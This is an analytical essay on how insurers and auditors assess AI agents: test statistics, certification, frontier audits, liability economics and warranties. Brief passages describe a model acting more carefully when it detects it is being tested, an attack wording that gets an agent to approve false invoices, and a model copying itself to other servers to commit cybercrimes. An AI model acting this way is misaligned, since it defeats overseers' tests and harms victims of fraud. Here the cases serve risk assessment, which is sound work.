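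Suppose the underwriter adds 300 hard messages about gas leaks to the tests. Agent A misfiles three of them, so the best estimate of its error rate is 1 per cent. At that rate, as in the earlier example, expected claims are $10,000 a year for each property manager. But a somewhat worse agent could also make three errors in 300. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 2.6 per cent, which would mean expected claims of $26,000 a year.

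A cautious underwriter will charge something for the difference. If the developer pays to test the agent on 3,000 messages and it misfiles 30, the best estimate is still 1 per cent but the upper limit falls to about 1.4 per cent, or $14,000 in claims. So the developer could get a lower premium by paying for more tests, even though its agent is no safer. Agent B's developer would gain much less from the same tests, because they would mainly confirm that its agent misfiles one message in ten.

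The underwriter can also set conditions, such as requiring a person to read every message that mentions a smell, a hissing noise or dizziness, and requiring the developer to report any change of model. The Wall Street Journal reports that brokers and insurers say conditions like these could help to police both the developers and the users of AI. For agent B, human review might do more good than a higher price, because it would catch many of the misfiled reports straight away, whereas the developer might take a year to improve the agent. If the developer refused to share its test results, the underwriter could decline to insure the agent or charge the same price as for agent B.

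### What a clean test can prove

Even when an agent passes every test, the result only limits how high its failure rate could be. After n independent trials without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

To derive it, let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. We want the value of p at which such a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

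(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one clean run in twenty would happen by luck. (This isn't quite the same as a 95 per cent chance that the agent is safe, which would also depend on what the underwriter believed before the test.)

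The last column of the table shows what each limit would mean for a developer that serves 1,000 property managers with 20,000 messages a year each, or 20 million in total.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 30,000 |
| 5,835 | 1 in 1,900 | 10,300 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |
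| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 |

Real certification tests fall in the upper half of this table. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* reports more than 2,000 risk scenarios for its automation products, and ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests. Passing all 5,835 would still be compatible with about ten failures a year at a single property manager, even if each test resembled an ordinary message. One failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

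An underwriter can find rare failures with far fewer tests by choosing cases where they are likely. Agent B misfiles one in ten hard gas messages, but that is only one in 10,000 of all messages. An underwriter who drew messages at random would need about 30,000 to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one such failure, but about 30 would be enough if they were all hard gas messages. This method only works for dangers that somebody has thought of, and the underwriter must also know how common the hard messages are to turn the result into an expected loss.

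Random trials are the only way left to test for dangers that nobody has listed, and these trials accumulate slowly. At 5,835 tests per quarter, three million would take about 128 years.

### How the limit weakens

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent and its circumstances stay the same, but neither assumption is safe for AI.

Munich Re points out that an AI system repeats a mistake until somebody identifies and corrects it. Similar tests therefore tend to pass or fail together. A tester who writes 300 situations and has a computer reword each one 100 times has 30,000 trials, but if the agent treats all versions of a situation alike, they count as only 300. The limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. If the developer fixes the failures and the tester reruns the same tests, a clean result may show only that the developer fixed those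 particular cases, so the underwriter would need new ones.

Trials without failures on an old model also prove little about its replacement. AIUC recommends a new assessment after changes to the model or its version, the standing instructions, the data sources, the tools, the permissions, the memory or the safeguards. These changes make up most of what a developer does in an ordinary month. AIUC recommends retesting only the parts that a change could affect, which saves money if the developer can show that the rest is untouched. That would be hard to show for a change to the underlying model. A developer that switches models every quarter may never have more than one quarter's worth of evidence.

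New uses can do the same damage even if the agent doesn't change. Agent A might move from flats to student halls, where tenants write in more languages and fewer know what gas smells like. AIUC also counts a change of scale, location or customers as a reason to reassess.

Attackers don't choose their messages at random, so the 3/n limit doesn't apply to attacks. If one wording in a million gets the agent to approve a false invoice, a test with 30,000 random wordings will probably miss it. A fraudster who finds that wording can use it every day and sell it to others, and for those messages the failure rate is close to 100 per cent. Simulated attacks are more informative than random trials, but they test the agent only against attacks the testers know. Quarterly updates to the tests help with this, but they make one quarter's score hard to compare with the next.

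Finally, a model might recognise that it is being tested, for example because the invented tenants have tidy names and the repair calendar is empty. It might then behave more carefully than it does in real use. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the careful behaviour more precisely. An underwriter could partly address this by replaying real messages or sampling logs of the agent's actual work. Logs are little help with severe misbehaviour, though, because the first case they record may already have led to a claim.

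### What insurers measure today

An underwriter might want to know an AI agent's error rate in one use, the quality of its developer's safety practices, or the chance that the agent will cause rare but severe harm. These are easy to confuse because good results on one may look like evidence about the others.

Munich Re measures an AI system's error rate in one particular use, which works well when errors are common enough to count. AIUC's tests measure how often a system fails under simulated attack, and an underwriter can't treat that as the failure rate in ordinary work. An agent that fails in 2 per cent of simulated attacks might fail far less often with honest tenants.

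Armilla and AIUC review safety practices through documents, and AIUC also examines code and logs. They mainly review the practices of the applicant, which often builds its agent on another company's model. Schellman notes that AIUC-1 assesses a specific deployment and leaves the organisation's wider governance to another standard, ISO 42001. AIUC also warns against judging an agent by its model supplier's certificates, since these don't show that the agent itself has been set up properly.

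None of these methods measures the chance of rare, severe misbehaviour. AIUC-1 addresses catastrophic misuse, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the requirement is to "implement or document guardrails". Zeltser cautions that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society groups. Counting guardrails doesn't give a probability of misbehaviour, and a few thousand tests can't either, because of the 3/n rule. For these risks, the underwriter has to judge how carefully the developer works instead. For the most severe ones, the underwriter would usually need to judge the company that trained the model, but the insurer of agent A's developer has no right to inspect that company.

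### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get that information. Independent experts would use non-public information to verify frontier developers' safety and security claims, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The lead author works at AVERI, an auditing institute, and the co-authors come from more than two dozen organisations. Two of the co-authors are from AIUC, which would gain from more auditing.

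Auditors would get far more access than insurance applicants give today. Depending on the audit, they might examine the model's internal workings, how the company trained the model and allocates computing power, and records of who decided what. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise documents that no outsider may see. The auditors would also look at models that the company uses only internally, because a model can do harm without going on sale.

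Audits differ in how far they rely on the company's word, so the proposal sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best that anyone does now. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
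- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

An underwriter could use these levels much as the invented underwriter used the number of gas messages. A favourable report at AAL-1 leaves more room for unpleasant surprises than the same report at AAL-2, so the premium could include a larger loading for uncertainty. But the levels don't come with failure rates, so the size of the loading would remain a matter of judgement.

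Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They propose periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, a fresh review after a new model or a serious incident, and continuous monitoring of the rest by software. An ordinary insurance policy lasts a year, so an insurer that relied on such an audit would need a clause specifying what happens to the cover if the audit lapses before the policy ends.

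In the plan proposed by Brundage and colleagues, insurers are mainly readers of audits. The plan lists them, alongside users, investors and policymakers, among those who need reliable ways to check that safeguards exist. It also calls for insurers to help pay for public research into the quality of audits and auditors, and for governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from coverage. When governments buy AI, they should require frontier companies to hold explicit cover for its risks. This requirement would bring insurers customers, in addition to the information they get from audits.

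The plan would also restrict the kind of arrangement that Zeltser criticises. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An insurer that audits its own customers has a useful stake in the result, but it also has policies to sell. Separating the two jobs would remove that conflict but would also reduce the auditor's stake in the result.

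### Whether good scores mean fewer claims

Examining an AI system is worth paying for only if the results predict losses. A developer might pass tests and keep excellent records without its system being any safer. To test whether the results predict losses, an insurer would have to compare many policyholders' scores with their later claims.

Suppose 10 per cent of policyholders with poor scores make a claim each year, compared with 5 per cent of those with good scores. With 100 policyholders in each group, the insurer would expect ten claims against five, a gap that chance could easily produce. It would need to follow about 430 policyholders in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. AIUC announced its first insured customer only in February 2026, so its own claims can't yet show whether scores predict claims. Munich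 Re has insured AI systems since 2018 and is better placed to find out, but its findings would apply to error rates in tasks like fraud detection, not to simulated attacks on agents.

An applicant's first test results for AIUC-1 may predict claims better than its final ones. Applicants repair what the testers find, so their final results will tend to look alike, whereas the first results show how a developer worked before anyone told it what to fix. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek a certificate, in which case certified agents would cause fewer losses even if certification improved nothing. An insurer could still use the certificate to set prices, since it needs only to know which companies are safer. To claim that its examination had made companies safer, it would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't go through it.

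Insurers may be tempted to skip this work and trust the test everyone else uses. AIUC warns in its submission that reliance on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If a shared test misses a weakness, every insurer that relied on it will have undercharged for the same agents, and they will all discover the error at the same time.

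## How premiums can reward or fail to reward safety work

Suppose an underwriter learns exactly how risky a developer's system is. That makes nobody safer unless it changes what the developer spends on safety, and the premium is the main way it could. Economists study this decision with a simple model. A company spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the harm the accident would do. The best level of care for society makes this total as small as possible:

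x + p(x)L

More spending raises the first term and lowers the second. So the company should keep spending until an extra dollar cuts the expected harm by exactly a dollar, which is where −p′(x)L = 1. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) used this model to work out when companies that must pay for accidents would choose that level of care.

### One piece of safety work, four situations

Consider a developer whose AI system might fail in a way that does $200 million of harm. The chance of this is 2 per cent a year, and safety work costing $1 million a year would cut it to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $4 million to $2 million, so the work is worth doing. (The numbers are invented, and the premiums leave out the loading. Assume for now that the law makes the developer pay for all the harm it causes, careful or not, which lawyers call strict liability.)

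A solvent developer without insurance would pay the whole $200 million. The safety work would save it an expected $2 million a year, so it would do the work.

A developer with only $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million in an accident. If safety work costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, it saves this developer an expected $0.5 million, so the developer declines to do it. Any developer with less than $100 million would make the same choice. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause and therefore too little reason to prevent it. Trout mentions a small offset. If an accident bankrupts the developer, it would have lost the money it spent on safety to victims anyway, which makes the work effectively cheaper. At a 1 per cent chance of an accident, this takes only $10,000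 off the cost.

If the developer has full insurance from an insurer that cannot see how careful it is, the premium is $4 million whether or not it does the safety work. The insurer pays for the accident, so the work saves the developer nothing. This is true even of the solvent developer, which would have done the work without insurance.

Finally, suppose the insurer can see some of the developer's care, and let q be the share of the improvement that shows up in the premium. The developer then saves q × $2 million, so the work pays for itself if q is above one half. This also holds for the $50 million developer, because it pays every year, through the premium, for harm that it could never pay for afterwards.

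| Developer | Yearly saving from the work | Spends the $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent, no insurance | $2 million | Yes |
| $50 million in assets, no insurance | $0.5 million | No |
| Full cover, premium ignores care | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects three-quarters of the improvement | $1.5 million | Yes |
| $50 million in assets, $25 million limit, premium reflects all of the improvement | $0.75 million | No |

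The $50 million developer has little reason to buy full cover. Without insurance or safety work, it expects to lose 2 per cent of $50 million, or $1 million a year. With both, it would pay $2 million for the premium and $1 million for the work. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof company that cares only about its average return never buys cover, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level. So a law or a customer would have to require it.

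Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory liability insurance tends to make companies take more care when insurers can observe that care, and less when they cannot. His *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) adds that if insurers cannot observe care at all, banning liability insurance could lead companies to take more care, because all their assets would be at stake. Shavell counts the extra risk they would bear as a drawback of the ban.

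### Small limits and large deductibles

The last row of the table is closest to what insurers sell today. Armilla's liability policy, for example, has a $25 million limit. Even if the insurer gives full credit for the safety work, the premium can fall by at most 1 per cent of $25 million, or $0.25 million. The work also reduces the developer's own expected loss by $0.5 million, because the developer would still lose $50 million of its own in an accident. The total benefit to the developer is $0.75 million, less than the $1 million the work costs, so it declines. The remaining $125 million of harm falls on the victims and does not affect the decision. With a $50 million limit, the developer would just break even. If the premium reflected only half of the improvement, the limit would have to be $100 million for the developer to break even.

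Trout reports that premiums for technology errors and omissions cover usually range from 0.3 to 3 per cent of the limit, or $75,000 to $750,000 for a $25 million policy. Even if the insurer waived the entire premium as a reward, the developer would not recover its $1 million. A discount on a policy of this size can encourage cheap measures, like a cap on the payments an agent can make, but it cannot fund a research programme.

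When an insurer cannot see how careful a policyholder is, it can encourage care by covering only part of the loss. Shavell gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 per cent. A person with full cover would not take the precaution, and would pay a premium of $10,000. With $60,000 of cover, the same person would bear the other $40,000, so the precaution would save them $1,200 on average and be worth taking. The insurer can work this out in advance, so it can charge only $4,200 without inspecting anything.

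A solvent AI developer could do the same by keeping more than $100 million of the $200 million loss, but the $50 million developer does not have that much to lose. Ordinary deductibles are much smaller, and each $1 million of deductible adds only $10,000 to the yearly value of the safety work. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour a lot, and cites a well-known experiment on health insurance. But patients regularly decide whether to see a doctor, and the fee is certain. A deductible on a 1-in-100 disaster probably gets much less attention.

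### Learning from claims

An insurer that cannot see a developer's care might still learn about it from claims. Raising the premium after claims and lowering it after quiet years is called experience rating. It gives even a fully insured company some reason to be careful. However, a quiet year may just be luck, so actuaries combine a company's own record with the average for similar companies:

premium = Z × own average claims + (1 − Z) × average claims of similar companies

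Actuaries call the weight Z the credibility of the company's record. A common formula is Z = n/(n + k), where n is the number of years on record. The constant k is the variance in yearly claims that comes from luck, divided by the variance in true risk between companies. When luck causes most of the variation in claims, k is large and the company's own record has little effect on its premium.

Suppose half of an insurer's developers do the safety work and have a 1 per cent chance of the accident each year, while the other half don't and have a 2 per cent chance. The variance from luck is about 0.01475 and the variance in true risk is 0.000025, so k, the ratio of the two, is 590 years. After ten years, Z, the weight given to a developer's own record, is 10/600, or about 1.7 per cent. A developer with no accidents in that time would get $50,000 off the average premium of $3 million. About 90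 per cent of the careful developers would get this discount, but so would about 82 per cent of the careless ones.

If the insurer can judge companies only by their claims, q equals Z, because the difference between two companies' expected claims enters their premiums with weight Z. The premium would reward the $1 million of work only if Z exceeded one half, which would take more than 590 years.

Experience rating works much better for frequent failures. In the earlier example, a property manager using agent A has one misfiled gas report every five years, and one using agent B has two a year. If the insurer counts misfiled reports and half of its managers use each agent, k is about 1.4 years. Z reaches 42 per cent after one year and 79 per cent after five. If the insurer pooled the records of 100 managers using the same agent, k would fall to about five days, and the insurer could tell the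 agents apart almost immediately.

Some failures also take years to lead to claims. A coding agent might leave a flaw in a bank's software that thieves find only five years later, when the developer has replaced the agent or gone out of business. Trout points to asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to costly lawsuits decades later. When claims arrive this late, a higher premium or a deductible may no longer influence the company that caused the harm.

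### Prices that follow sector and size

When Z is close to zero, nearly all of the premium comes from the average for similar companies. The insurer has to judge similarity by traits it can check cheaply, and the obvious candidates are a company's industry, its revenue, how it uses AI and which model it relies on. A careful developer and a careless one of the same size in the same industry then pay the same premium.

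Such prices can still reduce harm, because harm also depends on how much a company does. Shavell gives the examples of miles driven and oil shipped, and thinks insurers can usually observe such activity more easily than care. Suppose a careless developer with $50 million in assets serves 1,000 businesses, and the risk grows in proportion to their number. Each customer adds $4,000 a year of expected harm, but without insurance the developer counts only the $1,000 it would pay itself. It would therefore take on a customer that brings in $2,000 of profit, but would turn that customer away if it had to buy full cover at the average price of $3,000 per customer.

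The insurer only has to count customers to achieve this, but the price is too high for careful developers. Each of their customers adds just $2,000 of expected harm, so a careful developer charged $3,000 per customer would turn away some who are worth serving. Sales are also a poor measure of some kinds of AI risk. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe is a model that copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes while its developer is still testing it. A premium based on sales would not rise when the developer ran that test.

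### Conditions of cover

For rare disasters, then, the insurer has to look at the safety work itself. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can often check at low cost, with conduct such as how well a utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant. An AI developer's payment caps and activity logs are like safety devices, while its engineers' diligence in following up strange test results is more like operator training. If premiums depend only on what insurers can check, developers will tend to spend their safety budgets on those measures, even where less visible work would prevent more harm.

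Better records might help insurers tie premiums to specific practices. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that documented facts about an AI system's goals and safety architecture would give insurers the structured information they need to do so. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) proposes writing quality requirements into the contract and adjusting the premium as uncertainty about the system changes.

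In the Cato Institute account, an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it and attract customers with a lower premium. Suppose one insurer requires the $1 million of safety work and charges $2.5 million for full cover. The developer's total cost is $3.5 million, less than the $4 million that an insurer that ignored the work would have to charge, and the first insurer expects to make $0.5 million. But if it spent a lot to discover that the work was effective, it might not recover that money, because a rival could copy the requirement the next year and charge $2.1 million. Trout, following Abraham and Schwarcz, sees this as one reason competing insurers do too little to prevent losses.

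An insurer that cannot check the safety work in advance could include a clause that lets it check after an accident and refuse to pay if the developer skipped the work. Shavell notes that such a clause can give policyholders the right incentive. The solvent developer would save $1 million by skipping the work but face a 2 per cent chance of paying $200 million, an expected loss of $4 million. The $50 million developer would face a 2 per cent chance of losing only $50 million, an expected loss equal to the $1 million cost of the work. A developer with even less would save more by skipping the work than it would expect to lose. If the insurer refuses to pay, victims of the $50 million developer can collect at most $50 million.

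### Trout's framework

Whether insurance can improve safety depends on what the developer would do without it. The solvent developer would do the $1 million of safety work anyway, so insurance cannot improve its care and could reduce it. The $50 million developer would not do the work, so insurance might make it more careful about this risk and cannot make it less careful.

In a December 2025 article, Trout turns this into a general two-step framework. The first step is to look for distortions, forces that already push care away from the best level. These set the potential for a net regulatory effect. The second step is to assess how hard and how effectively insurers will work to prevent losses, which determines how much of that potential they realise. The moral hazard they must overcome grows with the policy limit.

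Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) stressed that AI developers are partly judgment-proof. By 2025 he thought this mattered less for the biggest companies. He assumed that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves, although many start-ups could not. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is only his intuition, but the simple model does omit much of what motivates them.

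It leaves out the value of staying in business. Suppose the $50 million developer also expects future profits worth $80 million. An accident would then cost its owners $130 million, so the $1 million of safety work would save them an expected $1.3 million a year, and they would do it without insurance. But if spending that $1 million raised the chance of running out of cash by one percentage point, the added risk would cost them an expected $1.3 million and cancel the gain. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this second position, because they worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare lawsuit.

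Another distortion arises when rivals can copy safety research. If a technique costs $3 million a year to develop and would save each of five developers $2 million, no developer will pay for it alone. An insurer that covers all five would save $10 million in claims. Trout also lists as distortions the damage that one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation and the overconfidence of founders.

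On the second step, he expects insurers to work hardest when they have a few large policyholders. Industry insiders told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention. He also expects more from insurers that specialise in one industry, and from mutuals, which their policyholders own. This leads him to favour compulsory catastrophe cover for a few frontier developers, ideally from a single mutual. (Trout says that his employer, AIUC, did not fund the research.)

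The framework is a useful checklist, but Trout doesn't measure any of the distortions. Two people could therefore agree on every item and still disagree about whether insurance would reduce harm overall.

### Customers and third parties

Trout thinks insurance can do less about harm to customers than about harm to third parties, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make a similar argument about lawsuits in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They say companies often have reason to make products safer even without liability, since their sales may fall if the products hurt people.

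To test this claim with the running example, suppose the $200 million of harm would fall entirely on the $50 million developer's 1,000 customers. The developer could pay them $50 million, so they would bear the other $150 million. The safety work cuts their expected loss by $1.5 million a year, or $1,500 each. If they knew this, they would pay up to $1,500 more for the product. Together with the developer's own saving of $0.5 million, that would more than cover the cost of the work without insurance. If customers notice only a share s of the improvement, the work still pays as long as s is above one third. For third parties, s is zero because they don't buy the product.

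Customers can therefore reward safety as an insurer would, but only if they can tell a safer agent from a less safe one. They soon notice an agent that is always slow or often wrong, so Trout's claim looks right for those faults. But they almost never notice that an agent misses one gas leak in ten. When customers cannot observe safety, they are not much better placed to reward it than a neighbour who never chose the agent, so insurance can help them nearly as much. Trout's own review of the economic literature supports this exception, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak.

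Customers can also leave after a disaster, which costs the developer future sales, and they can take precautions of their own, such as having a person reread messages about smells. But they can sign away their claims. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* models a case in which the company disclaims liability by contract and then spends too little on safety. If a developer's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, most of its customers' losses will never affect its liability premium. Insurance would then do little for customers even though the market had failed to protect them.

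The evidence from AI itself is thin. Trout cites a survey in which about 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, and he infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. He may be right, but the survey measured opinions, not spending. It also provides little evidence about harm to customers versus harm to third parties, since a biased hiring system mostly hurts job applicants, who are not the developer's customers either.

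### Harm that never reaches the premium

A liability insurer bases its premium on the developer's expected liability, not on the total harm the developer might cause. If courts would make the developer pay for only half of the harm, even an insurer that saw all of the developer's safety work would cut the premium by just $1 million, and the developer would break even on the work. If nobody could sue, the work would not lower the premium.

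A developer can escape liability for harm when victims can't tell who caused it or when suing would cost more than they lost. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms from interactions among many AI agents, since it would be hard to show which agent caused the harm. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this, because even a fully insured developer's premium is based only on the claims its insurer expects to lose.

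Avoiding lawsuits may also be cheaper than avoiding accidents. Suppose the developer could spend $200,000 on lawyers and record-keeping rules that halve its chance of having to pay after an accident. Its expected liability would fall from $4 million to $2 million, as if it had spent $1 million on safety, but the expected harm would stay at $4 million. An insurer might offer the same discount for either kind of spending. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

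The legal standard also affects the incentive to do safety work. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the $1 million of work, doing it removes the developer's liability entirely. For the $50 million developer, removing that liability is worth 2 per cent of $50 million, or $1 million, twice what the work is worth under strict liability. Without insurance, any developer with more than $50 million would do the work under negligence, but only those with more than $100 million would do it under strict liability. This is why Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence.

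Trout nevertheless prefers strict liability. He argues that courts in practice often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If no other developer does the safety work, a court may not blame a company for skipping it, and then no premium will reward that work. In theory, an insurer that covered the whole industry might even prefer to keep the industry's standards low. Shavell's result depends on courts knowing how much care is worth taking. That is hard to know when developers' practices change with every new model, so Trout's worry seems the more serious one for AI.

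Performance cover partly avoids these problems because nobody has to sue, but it pays only customers who have a guarantee. A neighbour burned in a gas explosion has no guarantee, so her injuries will raise a company's premium only if a court is likely to make that company pay for them.

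## What customers can infer from insurance cover

After an underwriter examines an AI agent, the developer sees the premium, but the developer's customers usually see only a certificate, a warranty in their contract or an announcement. ElevenLabs, for example, announced that its tests covered 14 categories of risk, but not what its insurance costs. Munich Re doesn't publish its clients' premiums either, though a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times republished, that its coverage limits go up to $50 million.

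Large customers can learn more by asking vendors for their full AIUC-1 report, which lists the agent's safeguards and test results so that customers can decide whether they are good enough. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani say that banks and technology companies ask for these reports. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. A tenant who calls her landlord's voice agent can't realistically ask for the report.

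Customers could use the premium to infer a ceiling on how dangerous the insurer thinks the product is. Suppose an insurer charges $250,000 a year for a policy with a $25 million limit. If it saw more than a 1 per cent chance of paying the full limit that year, it would expect to lose money. An insurer that expects to at least break even must therefore put the yearly chance of a full payout no higher than the premium divided by the limit. At the usual prices for technology errors and omissions cover, a customer who knows only that a vendor has a policy can infer that the insurer puts this chance at no more than about 3 per cent. Seeing the premium might lower that ceiling to 0.3 per cent.

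Customers can infer safety from a low premium only if the insurer wants to profit from the policy straight away. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data, according to a summary of an interview in TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). An insurer with such a plan may set a low premium just to win customers.

### Warranties as signals

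Economists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which buyers cannot judge a product but can see whether it comes with a warranty. They reason that a warranty costs more to offer if the product fails more often, so offering one is some evidence that the product is reliable. Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) is an early treatment.

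Suppose a warranty pays $1,000 when an AI product fails. A safe vendor's product fails 1 per cent of the time and an unsafe vendor's fails 5 per cent of the time, so the warranty costs the safe vendor $10 per sale on average and the unsafe vendor $50. If buyers will pay $30 more for a product with a warranty, the safe vendor gains $20 per sale by offering it and the unsafe vendor would lose $20. Only the safe vendor therefore offers the warranty, and buyers can tell the two apart without testing either product. The same is true for any extra price between $10 and $50.

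Suppose an insurer pays the claims instead. If it cannot tell the vendors apart and sells equal numbers of warranties for each, its average cost is $30 per warranty, so it charges both vendors $30 (ignoring the loading). If buyers pay $35 extra for the warranty, both vendors gain $5 by offering it, and buyers learn nothing from the offer. The table shows what happens if the insurer can see half of the difference between the vendors, or if it makes the vendors pay part of each claim.

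| Who pays when the product fails | Cost to safe vendor | Cost to unsafe vendor | Extra prices at which only the safe vendor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | $10 | $50 | $10 to $50 |
| An insurer that charges both the same | $30 | $30 | None |
| An insurer that sees half of the difference | $20 | $40 | $20 to $40 |
| An insurer that charges both the same, after the vendor pays the first $250 | $25 | $35 | $25 to $35 |

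Buyers can infer something about a vendor's safety from the part of the loss that the vendor keeps. Beyond that, an insured warranty helps them identify safer vendors only to the extent that the insurer can tell which vendors are safer. This is a serious limitation, because the young companies that most need an insurer behind their warranties are also the ones that buyers know least about.

The size of the payout also matters. Suppose each failure costs the buyer $3,000, so that the unsafe product causes an expected loss of $150 per sale. The safe product causes an expected loss of $30, of which its $1,000 warranty returns $10. A buyer who treats the warranty as proof of safety would therefore pay up to $130 more for the safe product. At that price, the unsafe vendor would also offer the warranty, which would cost it only $50 per sale, and buyers could no longer use the warranty to tell the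 products apart. A warranty that paid the full $3,000 would cost the unsafe vendor $150 per sale. Buyers would pay at most $150 extra, so the unsafe vendor would gain nothing by offering it. A smaller warranty can distinguish the vendors only if competition keeps the extra price below what the warranty would cost the unsafe vendor.

Golding points out in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* that earlier models assume every buyer with a faulty product makes a claim. If only one in five of those buyers claims, the $1,000 warranty costs the safe vendor $2 and the unsafe vendor $10, so a much smaller extra price is enough to tempt the unsafe vendor to offer it too. For failures that customers never notice, such as a gas report that is filed as a routine repair but happens to end well, a warranty costs both vendors nothing.

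Vendors could also publish what they know. Sanford Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) that buyers will think less of sellers who stay silent when disclosure is easy and reliable. The best seller discloses first. Buyers then lower their opinion of the rest, which gives the second-best seller a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. By this logic, the developer with the lowest premium should publish it and its rivals should follow. AI vendors' announcements show no sign of this. One reason may be that premiums are hard to compare, since they also depend on a company's size, coverage limit and deductible, and an insurer may set a low premium without examining the company closely.

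Disclosure may also cost too much, or the product's price may already convey some of the same information. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2015) models a firm that can either pay to disclose its safety or signal it through its price. The safe firm signals with a higher price if a safer product costs more to supply, counting expected liability, and with a lower price if it costs less because it causes fewer lawsuits. A customer would therefore need to know a lot about agent A's costs to learn anything from its price. The model also shows that a few naively optimistic customers weaken a firm's incentive to disclose. Customers who assume that an insured product is safe may have the same effect on AI vendors.

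### Vendors that advertise their backing

ElevenLabs is the clearest real case for agents. A customer can infer a fair amount about what its testers looked for, including invented answers, unauthorised actions and data leaks, but it is harder to know how much of this applies to a particular agent. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents, which other businesses have set up for their own purposes. It estimates that an agent built on the platform is up to 75 per cent of the way to its own certificate, which leaves at least a quarter of the work to be done for each agent. One of these businesses built an agent that answers property enquiries day and night, and got it certified in four weeks. A tenant who reported a smell of gas to such an agent would still not know whether anyone had tested how it handles gas leaks.

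The scope of the policy is also unclear. TBPN Digest reports that companies like ElevenLabs pick their top three to five risks and buy cover for those, so a policy might pay for a wrong answer about rent but not for an injury. ElevenLabs does not say whether its customers share one limit. If three million agents shared AIUC's stated maximum of $50 million, each would have about $17 of cover. The $50 million would be plenty for scattered mistakes, but not for a fault that affected all the agents at once.

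UiPath, an automation company, announced an AIUC-1 certificate for three of its products. It lists the failures the certificate addresses, such as leaked data and agents that exceed their authority. But a certificate alone doesn't mean that an insurer will pay for those failures. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Those results could be informative, since Kvist says that the first round of simulated attacks sometimes finds failure rates of up to 25 per cent, and that repairs often cut them by 90 per cent. An agent whose failure rate fell from 25 to 2.5 per cent would still fail one such attack in forty.

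Customers of Munich Re's clients can learn the most when the warranty has a simple measure of failure. With Barker's warranty on its valuations, for example, a lender knows what counts as a failure and roughly what it will receive. SeismicAI sells an earthquake warning system with a performance guarantee, but Munich Re's product page does not specify what counts as a missed earthquake or how much a hospital would receive for one. MKIII, which makes the loan model for credit unions, appears as a customer of both Munich Re and Armilla. From these descriptions, a credit union can't tell whether two separate policies cover the model or both companies are describing the same policy.

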